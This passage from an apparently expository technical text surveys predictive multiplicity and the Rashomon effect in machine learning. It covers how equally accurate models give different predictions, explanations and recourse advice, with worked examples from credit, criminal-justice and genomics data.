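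The difficulty is the number of possible trees. With ten yes–no features, there are over a billion distinct trees with at most three questions on any path, and over two quintillion with at most four. TreeFARMS avoids scoring them one by one by proving that whole groups of trees make too many errors to qualify. Suppose the cut-off allows 300 errors on 1,000 borrowers, and the first question in a group of trees is whether income exceeds $40,000. Some borrowers have identical records but different outcomes, so no tree can classify all of them correctly. If such conflicts force at least 180 errors on one side of the question and 130 on the other, every tree in the group makes at least 310 errors, and the algorithm can discard the whole group. It applies the same reasoning further down the tree, keeping everything it cannot rule out, until only the good trees remain.

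The score that decides membership also includes a penalty for each leaf (each end point of the tree), which keeps the trees small. A larger tree with the same accuracy may therefore fall outside the set. The penalty acts as a second tolerance, so an overseer should ask how the analyst chose it.

The paper compares TreeFARMS with several ways of sampling trees. On every dataset, TreeFARMS found many more distinct good trees than the alternatives, and more of them per second. The alternatives often produced duplicates or trees that missed the cut-off. One alternative fitted a provably optimal tree to each of many random subsamples of the data. In one comparison, it produced only ten distinct trees, nine of them in the Rashomon set. An analyst who retrained this way and kept getting the same few trees might conclude that the data allowed only one explanation, even though the full Rashomon set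 contained many other good trees.

### How many people could get a different decision

The methods so far describe how models use features. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) instead counts the people whose predictions depend on the choice of model. It starts from a baseline, normally the most accurate model, and defines two measures over all models within the tolerance.

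- Ambiguity is the share of people who receive a different prediction from at least one good model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single other good model.

Their illustration has 100 people and two yes-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The outcome is positive for people who have exactly one of the two features. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, but four of them get three groups right, each missing a different group. Any two of these four disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Each person gets a wrong prediction from one classifier and a right one from the other three, so ambiguity is 100%. The four classifiers are equally accurate, so they disagree this much even when the tolerance is zero.

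Two models that answer a yes–no question can disagree only about people whom one of them gets wrong, so the discrepancy is at most the tolerance plus twice the baseline's error rate. In the illustration, the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, which the models reach. Ambiguity can be higher because it combines disagreements with many models.

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues compute both measures exactly with integer programming, a type of optimisation that can count errors directly. To find the ambiguity, they take each person in turn and search for the most accurate classifier that reverses her prediction. She counts towards the ambiguity if that classifier's error is within the tolerance. The search also shows how much accuracy would be lost by reversing each person's prediction, so an analyst can report results for every tolerance without defending one. If the computer runs out of time,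 it still returns upper and lower limits.

On ProPublica's COMPAS data, where the models did predict reoffending, they found a discrepancy of over 17% and an ambiguity of 44% with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. Replacing the most accurate linear model with another good one could change the predictions for about one defendant in six, and nearly half of the defendants each have a prediction that at least one good model would reverse. For these people, an explanation of the deployed model gives reasons for a prediction that the data did not determine. The other 56% get the same prediction from every good linear model, but they may still get different reasons for it, as the applicant with a score of 1.0 did under the lender's two models.

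These figures count even a small change in score as a reversal if it crosses the decision threshold. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, object that two models could give a person probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, which barely differ but fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Their alternative measures the spread of the scores. For each person, it weights the good models to maximise the average distance of their scores from a common centre, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. The result runs from 1, when all the models give the same score, to the number of possible classes. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give about 1.0002, and scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give about 1.44. A developer can use this to separate large disagreements from borderline cases. However, the applicant at 0.49 would still lose the loan, so a low value does not make the decision less arbitrary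 for her.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) finds that ambiguity and discrepancy vary considerably depending on whether models are judged equally good by their loss, by how well they rank people, or by how closely their probabilities match observed frequencies. It also finds that ambiguity can differ between groups. When models predicted rearrest, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. A single figure for the whole dataset would have hidden that almost every Hispanic defendant's prediction depended on the choice of model.

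### Keeping what the good models share

When good models give conflicting explanations, averaging the explanations can mislead, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They trained five neural networks on 1,000 simulated records with four features. The first two features had identical roles in producing the outcome, the third had a smaller effect and the fourth had none. All five networks predicted well, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 on an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91.

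Laberge and colleagues then explained one case in which the first two features had the same value, so a faithful account of the data would treat them alike. The SHAP values of the averaged network were 3.90 for the first feature and 4.65 for the second. Averaging the features' ranks also put the second ahead, with a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1. But one of the five networks ranked the first feature ahead, and averaging overrode that ranking even though the network was as credible as the rest, with the second-lowest error of the five.

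Laberge and colleagues propose asserting only what every good model agrees on. If all of them give feature A a larger attribution than feature B, the explanation ranks A above B. If they disagree, it leaves the two unranked, so the result is a partial order. In the simulated case, the first two features are not ranked against each other, but both rank above the third, which ranks above the fourth. Laberge and colleagues prove that any ranking in their partial order also appears in the rankings that the averaging methods produce, so their method removes claims from those rankings and never adds any.

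The five networks were a small sample, so their agreement is weak evidence about the whole Rashomon set. Laberge and colleagues provide methods that work with the set itself for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. Their partial orders can apply to a decision about one person, whereas reliance ranges and clouds describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. For instance, an applicant could learn that all the good models in the class gave her debts more weight than her age.

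Requiring unanimity means that one unusual model can rule out a statement that holds in thousands of others. As the tolerance grows, the set includes more models, so the partial order can only lose rankings and may eventually have none.

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) counts the models instead of requiring them to agree, and it also allows for the chance that different records would have produced a different set. The procedure has four steps:

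1. Draw a new dataset from the original records at random, with replacement, so that some records appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the whole Rashomon set for the new dataset.
3. Calculate each feature's importance in every model in that set.
4. Repeat many times, and combine the results into a distribution of importance values for each feature.

The resampling accounts for variation between samples, which a single Rashomon set does not capture. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* notes that swapping even one observation can change an importance estimate. A feature that seems necessary to every good model of one sample may not be necessary in the next. With the distribution, an analyst can say that a feature is important in nearly all good models of nearly all resampled datasets, which is a stronger claim than checking across models or across resamples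 alone would support.

According to the 2023 paper, the method separated important features from irrelevant ones and recovered their true importance in the data-generating process better than earlier methods. The paper also applies it to predicting HIV load. But the percentages depend on how one counts the trees. If each tree counts once, a large family of nearly identical trees can dominate the distribution without adding new reasoning. The percentages also don't measure the chance that a developer would end up with a given kind of model, since training does not pick from the set at random.

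The method needs a computable Rashomon set, which in 2023 meant decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models such as logistic regression.

### Leaving the single class

Most firms try several types of model before deploying one. *CASHomon Sets* searches across types by treating the choice of algorithm as one more setting. It starts with a pool of 8,000 configurations for each of up to six algorithms, including decision trees, boosted trees (large collections of small trees, each correcting the ones before), neural networks and logistic regression. Because evaluating them all would be slow, the method evaluates some and uses a statistical model to predict the performance of the rest, with a margin of uncertainty. The cut-off for a good model is also uncertain, because it depends on the best configuration, which the search hasn't yet identified. At each step, the method evaluates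 the configuration that would most reduce the uncertainty about the best performance and about which configurations meet the cut-off.

On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of 5% of the best loss, the resulting set contained 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks, 33 ordinary decision trees and some models of every other type. The paper compares this mixed set with the complete list of sparse trees from TreeFARMS. For one yes–no feature derived from the number of prior offences, most of the sparse trees had an importance close to either 0 or 1, where 1 denotes the most important feature in a model. In the mixed set, most values lay between 0.25 and 0.6. The difference probably arises because a small tree has room for only a few features, so it either uses a given feature or doesn't. An analyst who had only the trees could conclude that good models fall into two groups, those that rely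 on prior offences and those that don't, although this division appears to come largely from the shape of small trees.

The comparison also shows that "good" can be a low standard within one class. The paper plots results for three datasets, on breast cancer, car evaluation and COMPAS, and COMPAS was the only one where any of the optimal sparse trees performed well enough to enter the mixed set. On the other two, another type of model clearly beat every tree on the complete list of good trees. Weak models also tend to disagree more, and across the datasets the tree sets generally had a wider spread of predictions than the mixed sets, and larger errors. COMPAS was an exception, where the mixed set had both better predictions and a wider spread. Restricting the class can therefore exaggerate or understate multiplicity.

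The mixed set is also incomplete, because each configuration contributes only the one model that its training run returns. TreeFARMS, by contrast, lists every qualifying tree, including trees that no ordinary training run would find. *CASHomon Sets* acknowledges that varying the settings generally reaches only part of the Rashomon set, and it leaves the effect of the tolerance for future work.

Li, Barnard and Deng, in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, sample the set of good models instead of computing all of it. They argue that a sampler should work with any reference model and any loss, and that it should return a small set of good models whose attributions differ as much as possible. On a synthetic task and five real datasets, their method found a range of attributions at least as wide as that of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to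 about 100 times fewer models. A sample cannot have a wider range than the full set it comes from, so where the range was wider, the sampler presumably found models outside the class that the exhaustive method covers. Because the sampler selects models for their differences, its output is good evidence of how far explanations can diverge, but not of how often they do.

An exact method can show an overseer that a certain kind of model exists, but it cannot show how a model outside the class it searched behaves. Suppose that a lender deploys a boosted-tree model and an auditor lists every sparse tree within 1% of the best sparse tree. Even if none of these trees relies much on postcode, the lender's model might, because it is not on the list. But if the auditor finds one sparse tree that ignores postcode and matches the deployed model's accuracy on fresh records, the lender cannot claim that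 it needed postcode to be that accurate, even though the two models belong to different classes. The auditor needs only one such tree and should compare its loss with the deployed model's, since the best sparse tree may be much worse.

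## Retraining experiments: how often the explanation changes

A Rashomon set can include models that no ordinary training run would return, so a list of its members does not show how often retraining would change the reasons a lender gives an applicant. To estimate that, researchers train many models on one dataset, keep those that perform almost equally well, explain each model's predictions for the same cases, and compare the explanations in pairs.

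How often researchers find that the explanation changes depends on what they vary between training runs and what they count as a different explanation. Some change only the random seed, while others also change the model type, settings or training records.

### Credit and insurance decisions

Brunet and colleagues trained models on three public datasets to predict a missed payment (UCI Credit Card), a serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit) or an insurance claim (Porto Seguro's Safe Driver). For each dataset, they set aside 30% of the records and tried 408 combinations of model type and settings on the rest. The model types were logistic regression, a standard neural network and a tabular ResNet (a more recent network design). They trained each combination with three random seeds, which gave 1,224 models per dataset, and kept the 36 that best ranked people by risk.

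To measure the effect of the seed alone, they also took the best combination for each dataset and trained 100 more models on identical records, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the records. They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 held-out people under every model in both groups.

A lender would probably show an applicant only the main reasons, so the comparisons use the three or five features with the largest absolute Shapley values.

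- Two explanations disagree if their top features are not the same features with the same signs. The order and the exact values don't matter.
- Two explanations contradict each other if a top feature in either one has the opposite sign in the other.

Suppose one model adds 0.20 to an applicant's risk for missed payments, 0.12 for debts and 0.08 for a short credit history, and subtracts 0.09 for income. An equally good model adds 0.19 for missed payments, 0.12 for debts and 0.09 for credit history, and subtracts 0.08 for income. The explanations disagree because credit history has replaced income among the top three features by size, although no value has moved by more than 0.01. They don't contradict each other, because no top-three feature has changed sign. They would if the second model had instead added 0.01 for income, which is in the first model's top three.

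Brunet and colleagues averaged each measure over every pair of models and all 1,000 people. Each average estimates the chance that a person's explanation would change in that way if the lender switched to another model from the same group. The table gives these rates as percentages for the top three features, with disagreement before the slash and contradiction after it.

| Models compared | Reference for the Shapley values | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver |
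|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 36 of 1,224 | 100 random people | 79.4 / 36.5 | 59.9 / 11.1 | 76.6 / 13.0 |
| 100 differing only by seed | 100 random people | 51.1 / 2.3 | 35.6 / 2.4 | 43.4 / 0.2 |
| Best 36 of 1,224 | The average person | 83.5 / 46.6 | 66.9 / 6.6 | 78.4 / 19.2 |
| 100 differing only by seed | The average person | 72.1 / 7.9 | 54.1 / 3.4 | 48.1 / 0.8 |

The top three reasons differed in over 35% of comparisons in every setting, and in over half of comparisons in nine of the twelve settings. Some of these disagreements will be trivial swaps, like the one between income and credit history, and the measure does not distinguish them from serious ones.

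Contradictions are harder to dismiss, but they were often much rarer when only the seed varied. On the credit card data, with 100 random people as the reference, the rate fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. On Give Me Some Credit, with the average person as the reference, it fell only from 6.6% to 3.4%. Longer explanations contradicted each other more often. With five features, the rate was over 10% in nine of the twelve settings and reached 62.7% in one.

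Differences in training data may also contribute to the gap between the two groups, along with model type and settings. In the large search, the seed also decided which records each model used for training and which for validation, so the best 36 models could have been trained on different records. The seed-only rows are the better guide for a lender that reruns a fixed procedure on fixed data, while the other rows are closer to the situation of a lender choosing among finalists of different kinds.

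### Agreement on predictions is a poor guide

Brunet and colleagues tested whether an overseer could find unstable explanations by looking for people whose predictions vary from model to model. To measure this variation for each person, they took the entropy of the average prediction and subtracted the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, from 0 bits for a probability of 0 or 1 to 1 bit for a probability of 0.5. If two models give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the result is 0.53. If both models give 0.5, the result is zero because the predictions are the same, even though each is uncertain.

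They then compared the spread of predictions with how far the models agreed on the top five features and their signs. If stable predictions meant stable explanations, the correlation would be strongly negative. On the credit card and Safe Driver data, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 across the experiments, which is effectively no relationship. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so a wide spread of predictions was a weak to moderate sign that the explanations would also differ. An overseer with a new dataset cannot know beforehand which pattern it will follow.

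The decisions were much more stable than the reasons. With the threshold set to accept half of the applicants, two models disagreed on between 4.35% and 12.7% of decisions. The top three reasons differed in at least 35.6% of comparisons, so in roughly a fifth of comparisons or more, the decision must have been the same while the reasons differed.

### What the random seed changes

Brunet and colleagues' seed controlled both the starting weights and the order of the records. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, varied only the starting weights. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets (about dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 on a collection of news articles, then kept every network whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. They kept nearly all of the networks, except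 on the radar data, where they kept 51 of the 100. The networks they kept gave almost identical probabilities, with an average distance between two networks' outputs of 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Müller and colleagues explained the held-out cases with five attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, and compared two networks only on cases where both predicted the same class. The top-ranked features differed a lot in nearly every experiment, although gradient-based attributions were numerically close on the simpler tabular datasets. Both results can be right because small changes in value are enough to reorder features of similar weight. The results are reported as histograms without averages, so there is no single rate to compare with the 35% to 84% from the credit and insurance data.

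A common way to check an explanation is to apply two attribution methods to one model and see if they agree. In the same experiments, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten possible pairs of methods from most to least similar for each network. By the top-feature measures, these rankings were only moderately correlated between networks (0.57 to 0.73 on average, where 1 means identical rankings). Two methods that agree on one network may therefore disagree on another that is just as accurate.

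Apicella and colleagues compared networks trained on spoken letters, handwritten digits, synthetic waveforms and two image collections, again using only pairs that predicted the same class. They found that the starting weights generally affect the explanation more than the order of the records or dropout does. The overlap between top features tended to be lowest when the starting weights varied, alone or with everything else. This difference was smaller for images, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the experiment cannot show why. On the image data, overlap hardly changed as the tolerance went from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The disagreement there evidently did not come from including less accurate models, so a stricter accuracy requirement would not have removed it.

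The explanations of other models vary much less from seed to seed. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, used records from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, to train models to tell tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. One experiment used 100 boosted-tree models for each of 100 random splits of the patients, and the models for a given split differed only in their seed. The SHAP explanations of two models from the same split had an average cosine similarity of 0.984, where 1 means that the attributions are in exactly the same proportions. Each explanation was an average over 200 patients, which smooths out differences between individuals, so the result is good evidence that the overall gene ranking was stable but weak evidence about the explanation for any one patient.

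Deep networks on the same data mostly agreed too, but in 79 of the 100 splits SHAP separated out a group of two to seven networks whose attributions tended to point the opposite way from the rest. The most opposed pair of networks had a cosine similarity of −0.958, where −1 is a complete reversal. Bensmail warns against reading this as a reversal in how the networks classify, because SHAP explained the raw score for one class, and a network can add the same amount to the raw scores of both classes without changing any probability. LIME, which explained the probability, found no separate group. An overseer should check which output the software explained before treating opposite explanations as evidence of multiplicity.

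### Separating the model from the explainer

Because many explainers sample at random, even two identical models can get different explanations. Brunet and colleagues prevented this by using the same sampled feature subsets and the same reference people for every model, so that identical models would get identical explanations. This removes the most misleading kind of error, but some error remains because the Shapley values of different models are still approximations. Apicella and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing attribution methods, such as gradients, that need no random sampling.

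Müller and colleagues ran the sampling methods ten times on each case and increased the number of samples until the results settled. On the breast tumour data, the average distance between two runs of Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that samples subsets of features) was over 80,000 with 25 samples, the software's default, and 0.21 with 125. Some networks needed several times as many samples as others, so a setting that is adequate for one model can produce mostly noise for another. Müller and colleagues used 300 samples when comparing networks.

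Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's background sample separately, using five of each. Retraining generally mattered more on the smaller datasets, German Credit and a diabetes dataset, which have fewer than 1,000 records each. The background sample mattered more on Give Me Some Credit and an American income survey, which have about 45,000 each. Models trained on little data probably vary more from one seed to the next.

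The explainer's effect could be very large. For a transformer network on Give Me Some Credit, a new background sample changed the single most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons, with the same network and the same person. Brunet and colleagues used this dataset as well. Had they drawn new reference people for each model, much of their disagreement might have come from the explainer. (Part of the 42.9% may also come from the randomness inside SHAP that Hwang and colleagues could not control.)

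Explanations could be unstable even when the model was confident in its prediction. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model had less stable explanations for people with a predicted probability above 90% or below 10% than for borderline cases. When no feature has much effect on the score, a small error can change which feature ranks first.

Replacing the background records with a few cluster averages makes SHAP's results consistent from run to run, but it also changes what SHAP computes. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared explanations produced this way with ones that used the full training data as background. In 78% to 90% of comparisons, the top three features differed by more than the study's threshold for notable disagreement. An explanation can therefore be the same on every run and still depend heavily on how the software summarizes the background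 data.

### Settings and automated model search

Bensmail's main experiment removed randomness from training by using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has exactly one best solution for a given dataset and penalty. Training with 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits produced 10,000 models, with an average accuracy of 98.4%. Strongly penalised models were on average 0.21 percentage points more accurate than weakly penalised ones, and the two kinds made the same prediction in about 99% of cases.

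The strongly and weakly penalised models still ranked different genes highly. LIME placed the gene HMGCS2 among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models, and in none for weakly penalised models. It placed CCK in the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised ones. SHAP explanations also changed with the penalty. SHAP involves no sampling for these models, so randomness in the explainer cannot have caused the change.

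A likely reason is that many genes rise and fall together, so a model can use one in place of another, as it can with income and bank deposits. When Bensmail compressed the genes into uncorrelated components, the models no longer fell into distinguishable groups. Because compression also discards much of the data, Bensmail treats this result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

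Few readers of a gene list will ask about the penalty. The default search in scikit-learn, a popular software library, tries ten penalty strengths that cover both kinds of model. Cross-validation then selects one, and because the differences in accuracy are so small, the choice could easily depend on how the patients happened to be split.

AutoML software automates this kind of search over many types of model and returns the best one. A user who looks through the other candidates could choose one for its convenient explanation, a practice known as x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared how far two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, leave room for this on 28 yes–no prediction tasks. For each feature, they find the share of good models that rank it among their k most important. Their measure is

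XHack = 1 − (the largest such share for any feature)

If the most widely shared feature is in the top k of only 40% of good models, XHack is 0.6.

Woźnica and colleagues found that AutoGluon produced more good models than H2O, with more stable explanations and predictions that diverged less. They conclude that H2O's users are considerably more exposed to x-hacking. The gap between the two tools persisted at every tolerance they tried, but part of it may come from the set-up. Memory errors forced them to cap H2O at 20 models, and they measured importance differently for H2O's deep networks than for the other models.

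They also go too far in interpreting a score of zero to mean that no manipulation is possible. Every good credit model might have income among its top three features, giving a score of zero, while only half have postcode there. A lender that wanted to hide its reliance on postcode could then pick a model from the other half.

### Averages and votes

Averaging over many models is an obvious remedy when one model's explanation depends on arbitrary choices. Genomics researchers often do this, and Bensmail simulated the practice. Each of 50 simulated researchers combined ten splits with ten penalty strengths, averaged the explanations from all 100 combinations, and reported the top 50 genes. Each did this twice on the same splits, once with penalties centred on a strong value and once on a weak one.

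Twelve genes were characteristic of weakly penalised models, and none appeared in any report from the strong-penalty search. Of the twelve characteristic of strongly penalised models, seven were missing from every report from the weak-penalty search. The two searches differed in average accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. If a researcher had set aside the 25 genes that both kinds of model share and taken the next ten to the laboratory, the lists from the two searches would have had 2.4 genes in common on average. Averaging replaced the arbitrary choice of a model with an arbitrary choice of which range of models to average, which a reader is even less likely to notice.

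Another objection is that an average may not describe any model. If income adds 10 points to an applicant's score under one model and subtracts 10 under another, the average of zero suggests that income made no difference, even though it mattered in both. In the simulation, with a more typical range of penalties, the single model closest to the report had about 41 of the 50 reported genes in its own top 50. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the report also combined the genes of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any of the individual models they had averaged.

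The mismatch was worse when Bensmail reconstructed Lewis and Kemp's published workflow for predicting which tumours resist radiation and refitted the model on 20 random resamples of 915 tumours. Two refits typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The closest refit's top 50 contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene on that list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

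Each refit had its own test patients, so the explanations might have differed because the patients did. Bensmail ruled this out by explaining one refit on two separate groups of 40 patients. The two lists shared about 47 of 50 genes, while the lists from two different refits explained on the same 40 patients shared about ten. The refits may not have been equally good, however. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.745 to 0.883. Each refit had only 183 test patients, so some of that range is probably luck, but some of the disagreement between explanations may come from weaker models.

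The objection to averages need not apply to a lender that deploys the average of several models' scores. Because Shapley values are additive, the average of the models' exact Shapley values, computed with the same reference group, is exactly the Shapley value of the deployed score. If one model attributes 20 points to income and 30 to missed payments, and another attributes 30 and 20, the combined model attributes 25 to each. This correctly explains the combined model but neither component. If the lender deploys just one of the two, telling an applicant "25 points each" misstates how that model scored her. Bensmail points out that the genomics researchers never build or test the combined model, and that they usually rescale each explanation before averaging, which breaks the equality anyway.

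Deploying an average of several models also reduces the effect of the seed. If the lender averages 100 independently seeded models, the standard deviation of an attribution across retrainings falls to a tenth of that for a single model. But the average still depends on the lender's choice of model type and settings, so a lender with different settings and the same accuracy could get different reasons.

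Brunet and colleagues also mention selective ensembles, which Black, Leino and Fredrikson proposed in 2022 to make predictions and explanations more consistent. A selective ensemble takes a vote among models and withholds a decision when the vote is too close. Suppose 90% of possible training runs would produce a model that rejects a loan applicant. Two lenders that trained one model each would disagree about her 18% of the time. If each lender instead took a majority vote of 21 models, they would almost never disagree. But if only 52% of runs would produce a model that rejects her, the lenders would disagree about 49% of the time even with majority votes. In that case, it makes sense to withhold the automatic decision and pass her application to a person.

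Models that largely agree on a decision may still disagree on the reasons, since the two kinds of agreement were only weakly related in Brunet and colleagues' data. The lender could also take a vote on each reason and give only those that a large majority of the models share. Bensmail tested a similar rule by keeping only genes in the top 50 of at least 70% of a researcher's models. With LIME, this left 24 genes, and at least one model ranked all 24 in its top 50. But the rule dropped all 11 genes that were specific to the most strongly penalised models, because only one of the ten penalties in the search was that strong and those models could never make up 70% of the total. In the radiation workflow, the same rule kept only four of more than 22,000 genes. Like the partial orders of Laberge and colleagues, the rule makes explanations more reliable by leaving some information out.

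Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an average only together with its spread, or with how often each feature is among the most important. An overseer might learn, for instance, that debts were a top-three reason for refusing an applicant in 96 of 100 retrained models, and credit history in 40. She could then treat debts as a reason that the lender's procedure reliably produces and credit history as one that depends heavily on the seed. The applicant would still need the explanation of the model that refused her, since credit history may have been decisive there. Most lenders could do this only for a sample of decisions because of the computing time required. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases with a single model.

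## Tests of recourse: whether advice from one model works under another

An applicant has to act on advice before she finds out whether it works. Suppose the lender tells her that higher monthly deposits would get her approved, and she spends six months arranging them. If the lender has since retrained its model or replaced it with another of the final candidates, it may refuse her again based on the new model.

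### Why the cheapest change is fragile

A recourse method starts from the applicant's record and searches for the closest record that the model would approve. Distance stands in for effort, and is often measured as the straight-line distance after all the features are put on the same scale. Developers can also rule out changes to features such as age.

The search looks for the closest record, so it stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, even though going further would raise the score. The recommended record therefore has almost no margin, and a slightly different boundary can turn the approval back into a refusal.

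In the lender's income-and-deposits example, the applicant at (1, 1) scores 1.0 under both the best model and the rival. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 1.2. The table gives her score after each of four possible changes, which are measured in standard deviations. The last column gives her score under the rival's mirror image, which has the same error as the rival.

| Change | Best model (0.5, 0.5) | Rival (1.1, −0.1) | Mirror image (−0.1, 1.1) |
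|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits up 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| Income up 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Both up 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Income up 0.18, deposits down 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

Raising deposits by 0.4 gets her approved under the best model, but under the rival it lowers her score to 0.96, further from approval than where she started. Raising income by 0.4 works under both models but fails under the mirror image. Raising each by 0.2 works under all three, because each model's weights add up to 1.

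A method that adds up the changes would get the same total for each of the first three rows, so under the best model it could recommend any of them. Raising both is the smallest change by straight-line distance, but only because the best model weights them equally. If the lender had deployed the rival, the smallest change would be the one in the last row, which fails under both other models.

### Early tests on credit records and deep networks

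*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tested whether advice computed for one model also worked under others with similar error rates (within about 5 percentage points). It used linear models and random forests on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC (home-equity loan records).

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared two kinds of advice. "Sparse" methods look for the smallest change that reverses the decision. "Data-supported" methods also require the new record to resemble real ones, which the researchers enforced with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. Data-supported advice carried over to other models more often than sparse advice in every comparison except one, when advice from a random forest was applied to a linear model on the HELOC dataset. Data-supported advice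 probably carries over better because it moves applicants towards people who repaid and whom the model approved, and other good models must also classify most of those people correctly.

This data-supported advice requires larger changes from the applicant than the sparse advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that with a perfect autoencoder the changes would be less than twice as large, and they expect a larger gap in practice. In one of their examples, the model had refused a 36-year-old with three payments 30–59 days late and four more than 90 days late. The data-supported method recommended a record with no late payments. One sparse method recommended two payments 30–59 days late instead of three, and two payments 60–89 days late instead of none. This is a small change to the record, but it would not be sensible to advise a borrower to make payments later.

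The paper also derives an upper limit on the average change an applicant must make to satisfy two models at once. This limit depends on how the models treat people whom at least one of them refuses, and not directly on overall accuracy. Two models with the same test score could therefore still require large changes for recourse if they disagree mostly about refused applicants.

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained neural networks with either a new random seed or one training record different, and kept every other setting the same. A lender would normally consider these changes trivial, but counterfactuals from common methods failed in the retrained networks up to 94% of the time on tabular datasets that included German Credit.

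Earlier researchers had suggested making counterfactuals more reliable by moving them further past the decision boundary. This works for a linear model, which has only one boundary. A deep network's boundary can bend, so a record that moves away from one part of it may approach another. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with a single hidden layer. In their experiments, counterfactuals further from the original record sometimes failed more often than closer ones, and in all but one case distance explained only about 5% of the variation in failure rates.

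Stable Neighbor Search looks for a record where the network is confident and its output changes slowly nearby. Suppose a record's score is 0.3 above the threshold. If the score can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, the nearest boundary is at least 3 units away. If it can change by 1 per unit, the boundary could be only 0.3 units away. In the reported experiments, the method gave more consistent advice than other methods while keeping the recommended changes small. The supporting theorem covers only retraining of the network's top layer, so the evidence for full retraining is experimental.

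### Advice that works across an ellipsoid of models

Stable Neighbor Search looks for safe places in one model. *ElliCE* instead uses an approximation of the Rashomon set and looks for advice that works under every model in it. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model and compute the Hessian H of its loss at the best weights θ̂.
2. Approximate the Rashomon set by the ellipsoid that H defines around θ̂ at tolerance ε, as for linear regression.
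3. For any candidate record x, calculate the lowest score that a model in the ellipsoid gives it, which is θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).
4. Find the record closest to the applicant's whose lowest score still reaches the threshold.

The square root in the third step is the margin for model multiplicity. It is large when x lies in a direction where the training records constrain the model poorly. In the final step, a developer can search all possible records or only those in the training data. The second option guarantees that the recommended record is realistic.

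In the income-and-deposits example, the ellipsoid is exact. Raising both features by 0.2 works under the three models in the table, but at ε = 0.036 the lowest score in the whole set is 0.97, which is too low for approval. The closest record that every good model approves requires raising both by about 0.49, 2.4 times as far. Raising income alone would never be enough, because income has a slightly negative weight in some good models. However much the applicant's income rose, at least one good model would score her at 0.87 or less.

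The guarantee covers every model in the ellipsoid, but for logistic regression the ellipsoid only approximates the Rashomon set. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer's weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover a fully retrained network, whose earlier layers differ. For linear models, the paper also proves that there is a single closest robust record, that a small error in the applicant's data changes the advice by no more than the size of the error, and that greater robustness always requires moving farther from the applicant's current record, unless the applicant already qualifies. For neural networks, the guarantee still holds within the ellipsoid, but these other results may not hold for changes to the applicant's actual features.

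The experiments tested how well the advice works in cases the guarantee does not cover. They used nine datasets and produced alternative networks in three ways: retraining with new seeds, adding random noise to the trained weights, and deliberately changing the weights until the loss reached the tolerance. Advice counted as robust only if it worked under every network in the collection. The table shows the percentage of advice that was robust, followed by the average distance to the recommended record, with a tolerance of 10% of the training loss. FICO is another name for the home-equity records.

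| Dataset and method | Retrained networks | Random noise in weights | Weights pushed to the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, ElliCE | 100% / 3.53 | 100% / 4.91 | 100% / 5.06 |
| FICO, Interval Abstractions | 100% / 4.00 | 100% / 5.67 | 96% / 5.70 |
| FICO, T:Rex | 83% / 3.12 | 1% / 3.07 | 0% / 2.77 |
| Diabetes, ElliCE | 98% / 2.15 | 99% / 3.05 | 98% / 3.22 |
| Diabetes, T:Rex | 94% / 2.47 | 90% / 4.18 | 94% / 4.18 |
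| Diabetes, ROAR | 86% / 1.86 | 40% / 1.86 | 31% / 1.86 |

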